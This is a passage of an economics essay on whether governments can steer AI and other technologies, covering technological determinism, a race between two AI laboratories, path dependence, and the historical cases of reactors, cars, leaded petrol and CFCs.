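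China's record is harder to interpret. Acemoglu cites one study that found no gain in firms' productivity from recent industrial policy, and another that found serious distortions in academic research when officials set incentives from above. Acemoglu and colleagues write that many of China's world-famous firms nevertheless came out of this system, which subsidises many competitors and lets most of them fail. Both claims could be true, since a few very successful firms need not raise average productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

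How a government chooses seems to matter as much as whether it chooses at all, since open-ended American defence contracts led to more successful innovations than traditional contracts did. When an agency invites proposals, firms contribute knowledge of what is possible that officials would otherwise need to have themselves.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato goes further, arguing in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments have often taken the early risks that private investors avoid. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that American public agencies funded. She thinks the public should share in the profits of the companies it backs as well as the losses, but it did not share in Tesla's profits.

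Critics reply that Mazzucato counts the successes without counting everything else governments paid for. They also point out that the armed forces funded satellite positioning to guide weapons and ships, and that private firms later found most of its consumer uses. Matt Ridley, a British science writer whom Acemoglu cites, argues that innovation advances step by step and that governments inevitably hamper it by trying to influence its direction. Mazzucato's examples refute this sweeping claim, but they don't show that the officials who funded these technologies foresaw the smartphone. A government would need some foresight of that kind to steer AI towards workers.

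None of these programmes tried to distinguish technologies that help workers from those that replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that it is hard to target such technologies "in the abstract", so they start with health care and education. In America, government insurance pays for 43 per cent of health spending, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. A 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't. Within a decade, nearly all hospitals had them, up from about 10 per cent. Public money can therefore spread a chosen technology quickly, whether or not the choice is a good one.

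### Measuring a harm or choosing a winner

Acemoglu answers the objection from knowledge by arguing that governments can correct a measurable distortion without "superior information". Officials who tax carbon need to estimate the damage a ton does, but they don't have to know whether wind, solar or nuclear power will replace coal. Firms work that out, using the local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could have. On this view, EIG's objection applies to officials who choose technologies, not to those who correct prices.

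The distinction is sound for carbon because a ton does the same damage whoever burns it, and an inspector can measure the amount. Automation has no such unit, so an official who wanted to tax it would have to decide whether Empowerment Companion counts as automation, and the answer depends on how each employer uses it. The harm from automation is also harder to estimate, and Acemoglu describes his own estimates of such harms as rough.

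Changing the price of labour would avoid much of this difficulty. If a government lowered payroll taxes, every firm would have more reason to use workers, and no official would have to classify any software. Firms that knew of a profitable way to combine people with AI would choose it, and so-so technologies would become less profitable. This proposal withstands EIG's objection best. But it rewards employing a warehouse picker as much as creating a new skilled trade, and nobody has measured how far it would change what AI companies develop.

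Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that governments could also reduce the need for foresight by acting once a technology's effects are clear. A government could announce now that it will later tax AI tools that turn out to have lowered the wages of poorer workers. Developers, who may know more about their tools than officials do, would then have a reason to avoid building such tools. But someone would still have to establish what caused the fall in wages. Feigenbaum and Gross could do so for telephone operators because some cities automated years before others. Comparing cities in this way is harder for AI because a new model usually becomes available in all of them on the same day.

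## Whether anyone chooses the direction

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physics and competition have already fixed the course of technology. They therefore deny that developers could build something else, which arguments about steering AI towards workers assume. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### The determinist case

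They start from the observation that inventions tend to appear soon after their parts exist, often in two places at once. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

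Barnett and colleagues argue that rivalry limits which technologies a country can give up. A country can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, because it can burn coal instead. But if a technology offers a large and quick advantage, rivals will adopt it and leave behind any country that doesn't. Their examples are nuclear weapons and encryption, on which American controls collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They put full automation in the same class because it removes the need for workers. A factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, whereas even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in each room.

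They also make a separate claim that the result will be good. In *Life after work* (2025), they expect wages to collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but expect people to live well on investments and government payments. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

The argument about inevitability doesn't support this forecast. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, but an inevitable outcome may not be one that people want. The forecast also depends on governments choosing to share the money. Their example is Qatar, where migrants do most of the work and citizens receive generous pensions. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that many other oil states have treated their citizens badly, and that Barnett himself had estimated a two-in-three chance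 that wages would fall below subsistence within a century.

Determinism also doesn't justify leaving technology to the market. If Barnett and colleagues are right, expensive labour still leads firms to automate, as Hicks thought, but its price only reflects what physics allows and what rivals are about to do. Technology would take no better direction under secure property rights than under a ministry, and a payroll tax cut would change only the timing of automation. People who reject determinism don't have to trust prices either. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject both determinism and reliance on prices in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, and want caps on resource use and priority for AI tools over autonomous agents.

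### Three replies

Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence for a fixed direction of technology than it seems. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire because telegraph companies would pay well for that. Two people with the same science and the same paying customers will often find the same answer, but we can't infer from this what they would have found if customers had wanted something else.

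Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, gives examples of inventions that were not soon followed by the expected next step. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A determinist can answer that everyone eventually developed these technologies, but that kind of prediction cannot be refuted because it gives no date.

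His practical claim is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing defences against hacking before better ways to hack. He calls this differential development, and his main example is renewable energy. Germany's law of 2000 promised owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents for each unit of electricity for 20 years, many times the wholesale price. Manufacturers grew, learned and cut their costs until solar could compete without help. (Drago puts renewables at close to half of electricity production. That is nearer their share of generating capacity; they supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024.)

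Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that solar power only had to do the same job as coal, whereas AI that assists people would have to compete with AI that works without them. Drago suggests it could compete through specialised tools, and through personal models that use information about their user that no general model has. He admits he can't guarantee these would stay competitive. He also sells one of them, so he has a commercial interest in his answer, just as Mechanize does in its own.

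Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. People could get better at it, perhaps with AI that helps them forecast and negotiate, and a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. He describes a race between people building such tools and people building technology that leaves humans powerless, though nobody has measured who is ahead.

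In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much more of the determinism. Rice needs shared irrigation and wheat suits family farms, and the societies that grow them differ accordingly. This worries Keller because a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well. Even if the outcome is fixed, how we reach it matters. The United States, Canada, Australia and India all left British rule, but only India's independence displaced millions of people. Speeding up AI leaves less time to prepare, while slowing it down means more deaths that better medicine or self-driving cars would have prevented.

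Keller's reply is the hardest to answer because it holds even if the determinists are right about history. They concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A 20-year delay is a large part of a human life, and it may give people time to learn how to make a technology safe before they adopt it.

### A race between two laboratories

Competition can produce a result that none of the competitors wants. Suppose two laboratories share a market worth 100. Each can wait for safety tests or race to release its model. A laboratory that races while its rival waits takes 80 of the 100, and racing costs it 5. The table shows one laboratory's earnings.

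| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 50 | 20 |
| It races | 75 | 45 |

A laboratory earns 25 more by racing than by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both race, and each earns 45 instead of the 50 it would earn if both waited. Suppose each release also does 40 of harm to outsiders. If a government charges each laboratory 40 for racing, a laboratory that races earns 35 against a waiting rival and 5 against a racing one. Waiting now earns more in both cases, so both wait.

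If the rival is abroad and pays nothing, it still races, while the laboratory that pays the charge waits and earns 20. Whether the charge helps depends on the kind of harm. If each model harms only the people around its own users, total harm falls from 80 to 40. But if the danger comes from the technology existing at all, for example because anyone can copy a published design, one release does as much damage as two. The charge then prevents no harm, and the less careful firm gets the market. A charge can prevent this kind of harm only if every rival pays it.

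A country can sometimes charge foreign rivals at the border, as the European Union has begun to do for the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement. A border charge doesn't work for a weapon, or for a file that anyone can download. When the competitors are states, they also have no government above them to collect the charge, and they want security, which a tax can't easily outweigh. They need an agreement that lets each check whether the others are complying, and some way to punish cheating.

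Suppose a release also endangers the laboratories themselves, so that any release by either one lowers both laboratories' payoffs by 30. Racing against a waiting rival now earns 45, less than the 50 from waiting. If the rival races, waiting earns −10 and racing earns 15. Each laboratory therefore does best by matching the other's choice, and should wait only if it thinks its rival has less than a one-in-six chance of racing.

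In this version, the belief that a race is inevitable can cause one. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. They trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build a superintelligent machine. Inspectors might achieve more than a tax if they could show each laboratory that the other was waiting.

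### Arthur's island

A group can end up somewhere nobody chose even without rivalry. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. By chance, a few more drivers pick one side, others join them for safety, and soon everyone drives there, whether or not it is the better side. Paying a few drivers to switch would not change this. Sweden, which drove on the left, switched sides by law. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters opposed the change, but parliament went ahead, and everybody moved to the right on 3 September 1967.

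The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains Arthur's model with numbers in *Path Dependence*. Half of all buyers prefer technology A, which is worth 10 to them at the start, while B is worth 8. The other half have the opposite tastes. Every purchase makes that technology worth 0.1 more to later buyers, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. At first all buyers pick their favourite, so the lead shifts at random. Once either technology is more than 20 purchases ahead, everyone buys it from then on, even those who initially preferred the other. It takes about 440 purchases on average for one to get that far ahead, and knowing the buyers' tastes isn't enough to predict which it will be.

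In this version of the model, neither technology is better overall. In another version, all buyers agree on what each is worth. A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each purchase, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after her. After 90 purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that somebody could make money by preventing this. If a company owned B, it could pay the first 20 buyers to choose it, at a total cost of 63 in these units. B would then be worth more than A to new buyers, so the company could charge them the difference and recover its money by the 41st sale. They argue that if nobody finds it worthwhile to do this, the supposedly inferior technology is the best one available once the cost of switching is counted.

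In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David had argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach it first, and then kept out the better Dvorak layout. The paper found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior, and the ergonomic studies it cites put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. That is a good reason not to use keyboards as proof that markets fail badly, though Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of the typing schools.

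Their general argument works only if a company owns the better technology and knows it is better. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, and Puffert adds that investors in a new technology have no table of its future value. A later rescue also costs more, about 207 instead of 63 if 50 people have already bought A.

The argument is weakest where B's advantage is that it does less harm to outsiders. B's owner can charge customers for what B is worth to them, but can't charge other people who breathe cleaner air because of it. So no entrepreneur will pay the 63, however well she predicts the future, unless a law makes A's users pay for the harm.

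### Reactors and cars

Nuclear reactors fit Arthur's model better than keyboards do. *Pressuring light water* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956. But the American navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and had chosen one cooled by ordinary ("light") water, which first powered the USS Nautilus at sea in January 1955. The first large American power station, at Shippingport in 1957, used a design from a navy programme for aircraft carriers.

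In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices well below what they cost to build, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Liebowitz and Margolis describe this strategy, but here it promoted the technology that was considered inferior, according to Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. More than four-fifths of the world's working reactors now use light water.

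Prices attracted customers, but a military decision had already determined which reactor the companies knew how to build. The navy was choosing an engine for submarines, not trying to steer civilian power. It is harder to say how much the world lost, because nobody has spent as much on the alternatives and we don't know how good they would have become.

Determinists have a better case with cars. Of the 4,192 cars American manufacturers made in 1900, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and only 936 on petrol. Petrol cars then became cheap, and the electric starter, introduced in 1912, did away with the hand crank. That year an electric roadster cost $1,750, while a petrol car could be bought for $650. No government chose petrol over electricity or steam. Batteries were heavy and stored little energy, and it is doubtful that any plausible subsidy in 1912 would have changed that.

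Electric cars were slow to return. Gans notes that researchers knew by the 1950s how much petrol cars polluted, yet drivers paid nothing for the damage. In 1990 California ordered large manufacturers to make 2 per cent of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, but it dropped that target in 1996 after the industry objected. The lithium-ion battery, which made electric cars practical, came from consumer electronics, where Sony began selling it in 1991. Subsidies and rules in China, Europe and America then helped create a mass market for it in cars, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily and long exempted electric ones, nearly nine in ten new cars sold that year were fully electric. Norway makes hardly any cars, so its taxes are better evidence of how fast prices can change what people buy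 than of their effect on what engineers invent.

### Lead and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol also worked, but a tank of fuel needed much more of it, and nobody could patent it. Lead went on sale in 1923. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning the following year, but a government committee found no grounds for a ban. Prices had steered research towards the cheap, patentable additive but did not reflect the damage to everybody who breathed the exhaust.

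Government rules, helped by a market in lead allowances, reversed the adoption of leaded petrol. From 1974 large American filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Regulators then cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.1 between 1985 and 1986. Refiners that removed lead cheaply could sell their unused allowance to others, so regulators set the overall limit while trading determined which refiners made the cuts. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990, though food companies also stopped soldering cans with lead in those years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

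Each country could gain by acting alone on lead, because most of the damage was local. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants Midgley helped develop in 1928, damage the ozone layer for everyone, so a price or limit on them works only if nearly every rival accepts it.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the warning in 1974. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost more than CFCs. It resumed in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. Acemoglu's model would predict this, with the expected price depending on politics.

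Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and governments later replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 1996. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which removed much of what those countries could gain by undercutting members, and rich members paid poor ones to switch. The United States also taxed CFCs, at a rate that rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covers. Many firms switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to cut those as well.

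Barnett and colleagues could correctly point out that CFCs and lead both had substitutes, and so fit their rule. But good substitutes for CFCs existed by the 1990s because companies had expected a ban and paid chemists to find them. Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people researched earlier, so determinists can't treat it as a fact of nature.

### Few developers and fast progress

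Some features of AI make it easier to control than these cases suggest. Only a few companies mattered in CFC production, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply, and similarly few organisations can train the most advanced AI models. Drago adds that very few people can do the research. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion, then $1.5 billion when he refused. Researchers this scarce can influence what a company builds by refusing to work on it, though they will lose that influence as AI does more of the research.

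The number of developers may not stay small either. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halves in size every three months. If that continued for two years, the model would be less than a two-hundredth of its original size, and many more organisations could run or build it. An agreement among today's leading developers would still slow the most advanced work, but it would only briefly prevent other organisations from gaining any particular ability.

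Speed is a bigger difference. Governments took 13 years after the warning about CFCs to agree on a treaty, and the United States took about 70 years after the first deaths at lead refineries to fully ban leaded petrol for cars. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean 22 doublings in 13 years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even if it stopped after about three years, a government that waited for proof of harm would be regulating technology that had already been replaced.

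CFCs also offered no country a military advantage. Nuclear weapons did, and rivals agreed to limit them but not to give them up. Treaties that let Americans and Russians inspect each other's missiles helped reduce the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what a rival's data centre was training than to count missiles in a silo.
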